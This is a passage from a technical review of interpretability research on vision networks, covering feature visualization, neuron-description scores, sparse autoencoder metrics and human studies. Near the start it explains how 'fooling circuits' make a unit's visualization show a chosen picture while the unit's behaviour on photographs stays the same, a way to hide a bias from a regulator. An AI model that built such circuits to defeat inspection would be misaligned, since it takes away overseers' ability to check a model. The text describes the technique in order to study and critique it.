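A synthetic image is useful only if the unit treats it as it would treat a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this is false. They started with InceptionV1 and two of its output units, $F$ for feathers and $D$ for doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualization. This is an easy task, because the search begins with noise and never passes through anything that resembles a photograph. Three more units complete what the researchers call a fooling circuit:

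$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

Here $k$ is a constant larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$, say 100. For a photograph of feathers with $F = 8$, $D = 1$ and $E = 1$, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so $A$ outputs 8, the same as the feather unit. During feature visualization $E$ is 0, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. Visualizing $A$ therefore produces a doughnut, even though $A$ does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

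Replacing $D$ with a filter whose weights encode a picture can make a unit's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. Giving every output unit the visualization of a different class lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The loss comes from the classifier, which is wrong 0.5% of the time. On photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the altered network's prediction matched the original's 98.6% of the time.

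Their other method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added new filters to a layer of ResNet-50 and gave them such a large negative offset that they stay inactive for photographs and respond only to these extreme activations. The synthetic images for all 512 units in the layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

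Geirhos and colleagues accept that ordinary networks are not built to deceive, and present the attacks mainly as proof that a visualization can be disconnected from how a unit responds to photographs. They do think the attacks matter when an outsider inspects a model, since a company could use them to hide a bias from a regulator. An inspector would have some defences, because the original doughnut and feather units keep their true visualizations and anyone who knew of a particular trick could write software to detect it. The researchers expect that attackers would then adapt, as they have with adversarial perturbations.

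They also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If a synthetic "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer for ten classes using rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored around 0, so the activations for photographs of cats were no more similar to those for a synthetic cat than to those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

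The synthetic images might have scored badly just because the network had never seen anything like them. To check, the researchers used photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs from the same unfamiliar class were still much more similar to each other than synthetic images were to photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although synthetic images may be much further from photographs than unfamiliar objects are.

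Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The correlation gives every unit in a layer equal weight, so a synthetic image of a cat could activate the few units that matter for cats and still score near 0 because hundreds of others differ. The test also covered only the output units of one network. The researchers point out that an image can also pass the test and still mislead people about a unit, for example if the unit responds to grass and its visualization shows realistic cows on grass.

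### What the extremes of a function reveal

Better regularisers might produce images that pass this check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualization could guarantee. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that assigns every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer receives the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and must predict $f(x)$ for any other image $x$.

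A viewer who ignores the pictures can guess halfway between a unit's lowest and highest values and be wrong by at most half the range. The first theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the pictures guarantees a smaller error. For every unit, another possible unit has the same highest and lowest images, and the viewer's prediction for that other unit will be wrong by at least half the range on some image.

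A one-pixel "image" whose brightness runs from 0 to 1 shows why. Two units can both have their lowest activation at 0 and their highest at 1, even if one stays near its minimum until the brightness passes 0.5 and the other is already near its maximum by then. Their visualizations are identical, but their activations at 0.5 differ by almost the full range, so the viewer can't even tell whether a unit's activation there is closer to its minimum or its maximum. The second theorem extends this weaker failure to neural networks generally.

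Stronger assumptions about the function help surprisingly little. The results hold even if the viewer knows that the function is monotonic, meaning that it never reverses direction. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if the limit is strict enough. The viewer is guaranteed to recover the function fully if it is constant or a straight line with a single input, but a unit in InceptionV1 depends on up to 150,528 inputs.

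These are worst-case results, in which a visualization is unreliable if it leads to a bad prediction for even one possible image, including images no camera would produce. The theorems prove only that misleading units can exist. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training creates them, though they argue that their counterexamples are simple functions a network could easily learn. People who look at visualizations can predict better than chance which of two photographs excites a unit more. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because success on many real units doesn't guarantee success on the next one.

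The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and there is slight evidence for this. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people tended to make better predictions for units where the search for the synthetic image changed direction less in its first steps (rank correlation of −0.36 between the amount of turning and people's scores). A measure of the whole path's straightness showed no such relationship.

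The researchers advise using visualizations to form hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by other means, including real photographs. Photographs pass the similarity check automatically, but the theoretical problem remains because two units can share their ten most activating photographs and respond differently to everything else.

### Testing descriptions across the whole range

Many studies still rely on a unit's most activating photographs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), for example, uses a vision-language model to decide whether one concept explains all of a neuron's 20 most activating images, although it also validates this procedure with a prediction task on held-out images. Twenty images would be less than 0.002% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They can't show what moderately activates the unit, or whether other images that fit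 the description leave it inactive.

Several descriptions usually fit such a small sample. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". Recall is the share of activating images that a description fits, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit.

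| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If raters see only the images that activate a unit and say whether a description fits, they are measuring recall. Recall doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad, so for a unit that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet". The human check in *Network Dissection* had this weakness. Precision doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" both get perfect scores. Intersection over union (IoU) penalizes both errors and scores "pet" highest.

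Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any scoring method. One makes a correct description too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding labels. A sound score should fall in both tests. Of the 18 scores they examined, only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is only a minimum requirement. *Network Dissection*, for instance, uses IoU but first reduces each unit to its top 0.5% of activations, so differences among the remaining 99.5% don't affect its score.

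AUC, one of the scores that failed, is the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the unit more than a random control picture does. It is poor at detecting descriptions that are too narrow. If a unit that responds to pets were labelled "dog", pictures of dogs would still activate it more than almost all control pictures. *LINE* uses AUC as one of its main measures of success, reporting an average of 0.95 against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues knew of this problem and added a test that covers the unit's whole range of activations. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each photograph in a dataset matched the unit's label, and correlated these ratings with the unit's activations.

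*LINE* also came first overall in this test, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, and its best, on ResNet-50, was about 0.08. The researchers take the ranking as evidence that their labels match the full range of activations. The ranking suggests that the labels are better than those of rival methods, but with correlations this small, they predict very little about how strongly an ordinary photograph will activate the unit. SigLIP's mistakes may partly explain the low correlations.

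Human raters can replace SigLIP, but the cost is high. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people label every image in a dataset would cost about $600 for a single description of a single unit. Random samples don't solve the problem, because most concepts are rare and a small sample may contain no examples at all. The researchers therefore showed raters more of the images that were likely to affect the correlation, namely those with unusual activations that SigLIP expected to contain the concept. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weighted each image:

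$$\hat\rho = \frac{w_1 a_1 c_1 + w_2 a_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n a_n c_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the sample, $a_i$ is the standardised activation for image $i$, and $c_i$ is the standardised rating of whether the concept is present. The weight $w_i$ is the image's chance of selection under uniform sampling divided by its chance under the new scheme, so an image ten times as likely to be selected under the new scheme gets a tenth of the weight. This reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

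The other difficulty was that workers on the crowdsourcing platform were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If only one of a thousand images contained a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would report about 130 lizards that weren't there. The researchers combined several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was, which reduced the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy to about a fifth. Together, the two improvements cut the cost of their full comparison from $108,000 to $720.

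In tests on two vision models, a method called Linear Explanations produced the best descriptions. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and it outperformed newer methods that use language models to describe a unit in a phrase. Weighted sums have an advantage in this kind of test because they can predict that dogs will excite the unit more than cats, and that both will excite it more than chairs. An earlier method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, also covers more than a unit's strongest activations. It divides the activations into five bands and describes each separately.

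Neuroscientists face the same issue with real neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes monkey visual neurons in words, using both the images that excite each neuron most and those that suppress it most below its resting rate. According to the paper, using only the exciting images would capture just half of the range along which these neurons respond. This matters more for directions in a transformer's residual stream, which can take large negative values, than for InceptionV1, whose units output zero for everything below a cut-off.

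### Which claims activating images can support

If a label comes from the photographs that activate a unit most, or from a synthetic image, and nobody has tested it further, the evidence shows only that the description fits those images. Scoring the description on new images that cover the unit's whole range of activations can support the stronger claim that it predicts how the unit responds. Edited photographs can also support this claim if the edits change only the described feature. In current results, short automatically generated names predict responses only weakly.

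Claims about what a unit does for the rest of the network need other evidence. The rotated AlexNet lost most of its detectors but gave the same answers, so counting the units with good labels can't show how a network reaches its answers. Removing the volcano from a photograph silences the "volcano" unit and may lower the classifier's volcano score, but it also changes every other unit that responded to the smoke, the slope or the crater, and any of them could have caused the lower score.

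## Sparse autoencoder features and the automatic scores used to judge them

No single description fits a polysemantic unit well. If superposition is the cause, researchers should describe directions instead of units. Unit 55 of InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars, might then take part in two directions, one for cats and one for cars. Researchers can't tell from the architecture where such directions lie, so they have to learn them from the activations.

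Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have roots in vision research. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for small patterns that they could combine, a few at a time, to rebuild patches of natural photographs. The patterns they found resembled the edges and bars that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. An SAE rebuilds a network's activations in the same way, using a few directions from its dictionary instead of image patterns.

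### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $v$ into a longer list $z$ of feature activations, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat v$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(v - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat v = b_{pre} + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b_{pre}$ and $b_{enc}$ are offsets, and $d_k$ is the dictionary direction of feature $k$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

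$$\|v - \hat v\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Dictionaries can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) expanded the 1,024 numbers in a layer of CLIP into as many as 65,536 features.

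This loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful. The sparsest description of the activations is not necessarily the one the network uses, although researchers hope it is. Suppose the network represents beaks and feathers along perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$, and both are always active together, each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each has a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with one merged feature, in the direction $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, reconstructs the vector equally well with a single activation of $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the merged feature.

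A TopK SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active features directly. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, which lets a complicated photograph use more features than a plain one. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

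For a vision transformer, researchers also choose between training on whole-image vectors and patch vectors. Whole-image training uses one vector per photograph, usually the class token, so a feature can indicate that the photograph contains a parrot but not where. Patch training gives each feature a map of where it is active, but the map is only a rough guide because attention has already mixed information between patches. Researchers often use a feature's highest activation on any patch to decide whether it is present in a photograph, which makes features look much less sparse. If a feature were active on a random 0.8% of patches, it would be active somewhere in about 80% of images with 196 patches.

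### Variants for hierarchy and stability

Matryoshka SAEs arrange their features in nested groups and are trained to reconstruct the activations from the first group alone, from the first two, and so on. This is meant to put general features in the early groups and specific ones in the later. Pach and colleagues tested this on photographs of plants and animals by measuring how far down the tree of species the images for each feature still shared a branch. The average depth rose only from 3.3 in the first group to 4.1 in the last, and it dipped in between.

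Matching-pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time. They find the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on what remains. This process is meant to capture hierarchical and other concepts that a single pass through an encoder may miss.

SAEs can also be unstable. Two SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different dictionaries from the same data, as Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025. This weakens any claim that a feature belongs to the network, since a second training run might not find it. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) addressed this in vision models by requiring every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. Built on a TopK SAE, it found distinct features for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws,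 with a clearer structure than the plain TopK SAE. Stable features aren't necessarily correct, though, because a method might find the same misleading directions every time.

### What the usual scores measure

Researchers most often report how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Explained variance, or $R^2$, is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 1 is perfect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed that a high value doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions. They made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and number of active features. When all directions were equally common, three of four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but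 found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, explained variance was about 71%, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other types 7–9%.

L0 is the number of features active for an input. A short list of active features is easier to read than a long one, but merging two concepts into one feature also shortens the list. A low L0 can hurt reconstruction too. In one comparison by Pach and colleagues, explained variance fell from 75% to 31% as they reduced the limit on active features from 50 to one.

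Coherence is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary:

$$\text{coherence} = \max_{k \neq l} |d_k \cdot d_l|$$

for directions of length 1. High coherence means that at least two features are near-duplicates, so researchers want it to be low. But random directions in a large space have low coherence too, and a single duplicate pair among thousands of good features is enough to raise the score to 1.

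The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues looks at images instead of the dictionary. A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, rates the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images, and the score averages these ratings, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the feature:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation for image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of by the total weight. Most of the weights are close to zero, so that version can't produce the scores near 1 that the paper reports. Pach and colleagues presumably computed the version above.

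In CLIP, no ordinary unit scored above about 0.01. The best features scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in SAEs that had no more features than the layer had units. Average scores were much lower, from 0.03 to 0.23 across the SAEs. The scores depend heavily on which model rates similarity. The same CLIP units averaged 0.01 when DINOv2 rated similarity and 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model did.

To validate the score, Pach and colleagues showed online workers the 16 most activating images for each of two features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers to each of 1,000 comparisons, from 71 people in total. The majority answer agreed with the score in 79% of all comparisons, 56% of those where the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and more than 90% of those where they differed by over 0.8.

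The study shows that the score tracks visual similarity, but nobody in it had to name a feature or predict its response to a new image. Sixteen close-ups of koalas would score highly whether the feature responds to koalas, grey fur or round ears. A feature for stripes might score poorly, even though people could easily describe it, because zebras, shirts and road crossings look different overall.

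### Predicting activations from an explanation

A more direct test is to explain a feature in words and check whether the explanation predicts its activations. Researchers already do this for language models with an autointerpretability score, in which a language model writes the explanation and the same model or another uses it to predict activations. In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted the score to vision in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

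They train an SAE on patch vectors, divide each image into a 4×4 grid, and have LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe each square. For a given feature, they take the ten images that activate it most. They give Gemma, a language model from Google, the descriptions of the squares in five of these images, along with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and Gemma writes an explanation. It then receives only the descriptions for the other five images and five random ones, and predicts the activation in all 160 squares. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. One feature got the explanation "green vegetation", with details about leaves and grass, and scored 0.76.

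As a check, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions between squares. The average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the descriptions contained.

They also had people do the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. After the researchers excluded people whose explanations were missing or very vague, 16 participants remained. These participants saw the images themselves and predicted low, medium or high activation in each square. The language model scored higher than the average participant on both features, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Across 14 images, its scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is modest support for the method, because the comparison covered only two features, both easy to name, and no obscure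 ones.

The main experiment covered 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types (ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit), three vision models and three datasets. All of them explained at least 89% of the variance, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction evidently didn't make the features predictable from a short explanation. The scores may be low partly because LLaVA's descriptions can omit the detail a feature responds to, so a low score doesn't prove that people couldn't understand the feature.

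Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that established scores correlate neither with autointerpretability nor with one another, but their own results contradict the second claim. The share of active features, coherence, and the average distance between each dictionary direction and the nearest real activation were all strongly correlated with one another, with 0.6 as the threshold for a strong correlation. SAEs with fewer active features had more coherent dictionaries, which is the opposite of what the theory behind SAEs would suggest.

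The ReLU SAEs may explain this. Their coherence was identical to four decimal places on all three datasets, at 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for the other two models. Random dictionaries of the same size would have a coherence of about 0.3 and 0.2, respectively, so training probably changed these dictionaries very little from their random starting point. If so, their low coherence is not evidence of a good decomposition.

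The lack of correlation with the monosemanticity score is also weak evidence. Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as printed, which gives low values to any feature that is rarely active, however similar its images are. In all nine combinations of vision model and dataset, the ReLU SAEs, with half their features active, scored highest, and the matching-pursuit SAEs, with under 1% active, scored lowest. They also used a different model to judge image similarity for each vision model, so the correlation combined scores that weren't on the same scale.

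Most of these SAEs were also hardly sparse. The TopK SAEs kept 20% of their 12,288 features active, or about 2,460, to describe a vector of 384 or 768 numbers. Pach and colleagues used about 20 active features. Only the matching-pursuit SAEs, with at most 100 active features, resemble the SAEs that people usually try to interpret. They had the highest autointerpretability score in six of the nine combinations.

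### Comparing features with annotated concepts

Researchers can check SAE features against human labels without using a language model. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using the 312 attributes labelled in CUB and the 80 object labels in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They trained SAEs on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 and treated each feature as active or inactive for each photograph.

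The simplest version of their test looks for a single feature and uses the F1-score to measure how well the photographs that activate it match those labelled with an attribute. But an SAE may split one concept over several features, so they also built groups of up to three features, starting with the best single match. The procedure then sets aside the photographs this feature covers and adds the feature that best matches the rest, stopping early if the match no longer improves. A group counts as active if any of its features is active. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did, though on CUB both stayed well below a supervised probe on the original vectors.

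Larger dictionaries contain more accidental matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even then, a feature may match a concept only because it responds to things that appear alongside it. In one SAE, the four top images for the best "sports ball" feature all showed tennis, and one had no visible ball.

To separate an attribute from its surroundings, the researchers used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose breast changes from solid to spotted, or a street scene without its car. After automatic and manual checks they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their second score, TAPAScore, is the average change in the team for the added attribute minus the average change in the team for the removed one:

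$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

If the "spotted" team becomes active after the edit and the "solid" team becomes inactive, the pair contributes $1 - (-1) = 2$. For scenes, where the edits only remove objects, the first term is zero, so the maximum is 1.

Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching scores fell clearly without training, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score barely differed among the three. Another established score, which measures whether an SAE keeps similar inputs close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. These results are better evidence against relying on the established scores than the missing correlations are, because the researchers knew which features came from training.

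The two new scores sometimes gave conflicting results. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for CUB, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but that advice may not apply to larger training sets. CUB has only a few thousand training photographs, and for two SAE types, reconstructions of new images got worse as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. The decline was also milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs did best on the bird pairs at the largest sizes.

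Edits also affected teams they should have left alone. On average, 12% of the teams for unrelated labels switched on or off in the scenes and 21% in the bird pictures. One unrelated team in five is a lot for a test of selectivity, though Klotz and colleagues call these rates low. Faulty edits may account for some of the changes, since a blind recheck rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed.

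Annotated concepts can support the claim that a description predicts a feature's response, at least for concepts on the list. Klotz and colleagues describe agreement when pictures are edited as causal. That is true of the picture's effect on the feature but not of the feature's effect on the output, because the test never changes the feature directly.

### Random baselines

A trained SAE should also outperform one that has learned much less. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three restricted versions. The "frozen decoder" version keeps its random dictionary directions, so training can change only which inputs activate each feature. The "frozen encoder" version keeps its random encoder weights, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary. In the "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction can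 move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These results are for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma, averaged over three runs. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
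|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on an autointerpretability test where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match trained SAEs, and conclude that current scores can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

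The word "match" is too strong, because no single baseline equals the trained SAE on every score. The abstract compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each one. Across all the paper's comparisons of trained and frozen SAEs, the trained ones were significantly better in 30 of 30 cases for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The editing gap is also larger than it looks, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing therefore gets 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.05 above that level, and the trained SAE 0.22.

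The soft-frozen baseline can also learn a good deal about real features, which may be why it does so well. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have essentially no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature in the network. But a direction $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $r$ is the random starting point and $f$ is a perpendicular feature, satisfies the baseline's constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with $f$, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

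The frozen decoder's probing result is harder to dismiss, because its directions really are random. Among 73,728 features, some will identify a concept fairly well by chance or because the encoder has learned when to activate them. A researcher who reports the best feature for a concept should therefore also report the best one from a random dictionary of the same size.

For vision, Korznikov and colleagues compared pictures only by eye, using SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on CLIP and random SAEs of the same shape. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues made the closest numerical comparison, in which trained SAEs clearly outperformed an untrained one on annotated concepts. But a fully untrained SAE is easier to beat than a baseline in which half of the SAE is still trained.

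## Experiments with human participants

Automatic scores are a cheaper substitute for asking people, so researchers need experiments with people to check them. The task determines what such an experiment measures. Participants can rate how well they feel they understand a feature, describe it in words, predict which images or regions activate it, or predict the whole classifier's output. People who do well at one of these tasks may do badly at the others.

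### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Researchers published synthetic images of units inside a network for about a decade before anyone measured how much people learned about the units from them. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such experiment, which used channels of InceptionV1. On each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activate a channel, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant had to choose the one that strongly activates the channel, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

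In the main comparison, ten people chose correctly in 92% of trials when the reference images were photographs and in 82% when they were synthetic. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. On trials they got right, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that photographs helped more than synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 91% accuracy for photographs and 72% for synthetic images.

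Participants' experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. It also didn't matter much whether the researchers used channels that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as interpretable or randomly chosen ones. This is some reassurance about hand-picked examples, although a study this small could miss a modest difference.

Photographs had an advantage because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. A more important limit is that they made the task as easy as possible by using images from the extremes of each channel's range, so the scores are closer to an upper bound. They were also often surprised that participants had found the right answer for difficult channels, and couldn't explain how. Three participants said the weakly activating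 images had been important to their decisions, which later turned out to be a clue.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) gave participants a task closer to predicting an intervention, which was to judge how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. Participants were right 60% of the time without visualizations and 68% with synthetic images. Simpler visualizations helped about as much.

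### Comparing networks, with people and then without

By 2023, researchers had some reason to hope that larger vision models would be easier to interpret, since a network with more units has less need for superposition. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine models by giving online workers the forced-choice task. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. About 30 people judged each of 767 units, and roughly 76,000 of more than 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

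People scored about 80% on each of the nine models when they had photographs as references, and no model did better than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old by then. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every model.

The scores depended heavily on how extreme the test images were. For two models, the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of those that activated it most. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the less extreme photographs probably activate the units for the same reasons as the most extreme ones. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about its usual behaviour.

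Testing all of InceptionV1's units this way would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to rate the similarity of two images as people do. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating test images, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of reference images, and $s$ the average similarity between an image and a set. The probability of a correct choice is

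$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)] - [s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)]}{0.16}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the numerator is 0.4, $p$ is 0.92. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier, but no unit could then score above about 0.65, and many score above 0.9, so the researchers presumably divided by it.

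The score correlated with human results at 0.80 across units. Because human results are noisy, the researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82. They also used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. In a test with 236 new participants, people did best on the units predicted to be easiest and worst on those predicted to be hardest.

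Zimmermann and colleagues could now score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 scoring highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). Much of the difference between models came from a minority of units that scored close to chance. In a first exploratory test, sparse autoencoder features scored no better than the units of the original layer.

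Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with detectors that people find harder to read. Even before training, the network scored above chance, apparently because many of its random units respond to colour, so a good score doesn't show that a unit has learned anything.

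### Solving the task by elimination

Participants can answer the forced-choice task correctly without knowing what the unit detects, as Colin and colleagues demonstrated in 2026 while preparing their comparison of six vision transformers. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the two test images does too, a participant can choose the other one.

To measure how much this matters, they repeated the task for two models from the 2023 study. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of each unit's range, which give little or no information about what activates it. Participants should then have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9).

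In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline of 60% and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline of 53.6%. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible makes the two networks nearly equal, at 23/40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32. The experiment is strong evidence that raw scores from different networks aren't comparable, but it provides little evidence that either of these two is easier to interpret.

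The automated score probably has the same problem. Its formula gives a higher score when a test image is unlike the wrong set of reference images, so it can also solve a trial by elimination. Its close match with human scores doesn't rule this out, because the people were doing the same task.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which participants could not eliminate a wrong answer. They also tested sparse autoencoder features from the last layer of each model, instead of units. To choose comparable features, they gave every model the same 559 photographs, each from a different broad category, and selected the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction for each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

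In both tasks, participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heat map for each photograph showing where the feature is active. The heat maps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of each photograph and records how the activation changes.

In the clicking task, participants also saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. The researchers then looked up the percentile $p$ of the clicked pixel in that photograph's heat map. With $p_\mu$ as the percentile of the map's average value, the score is

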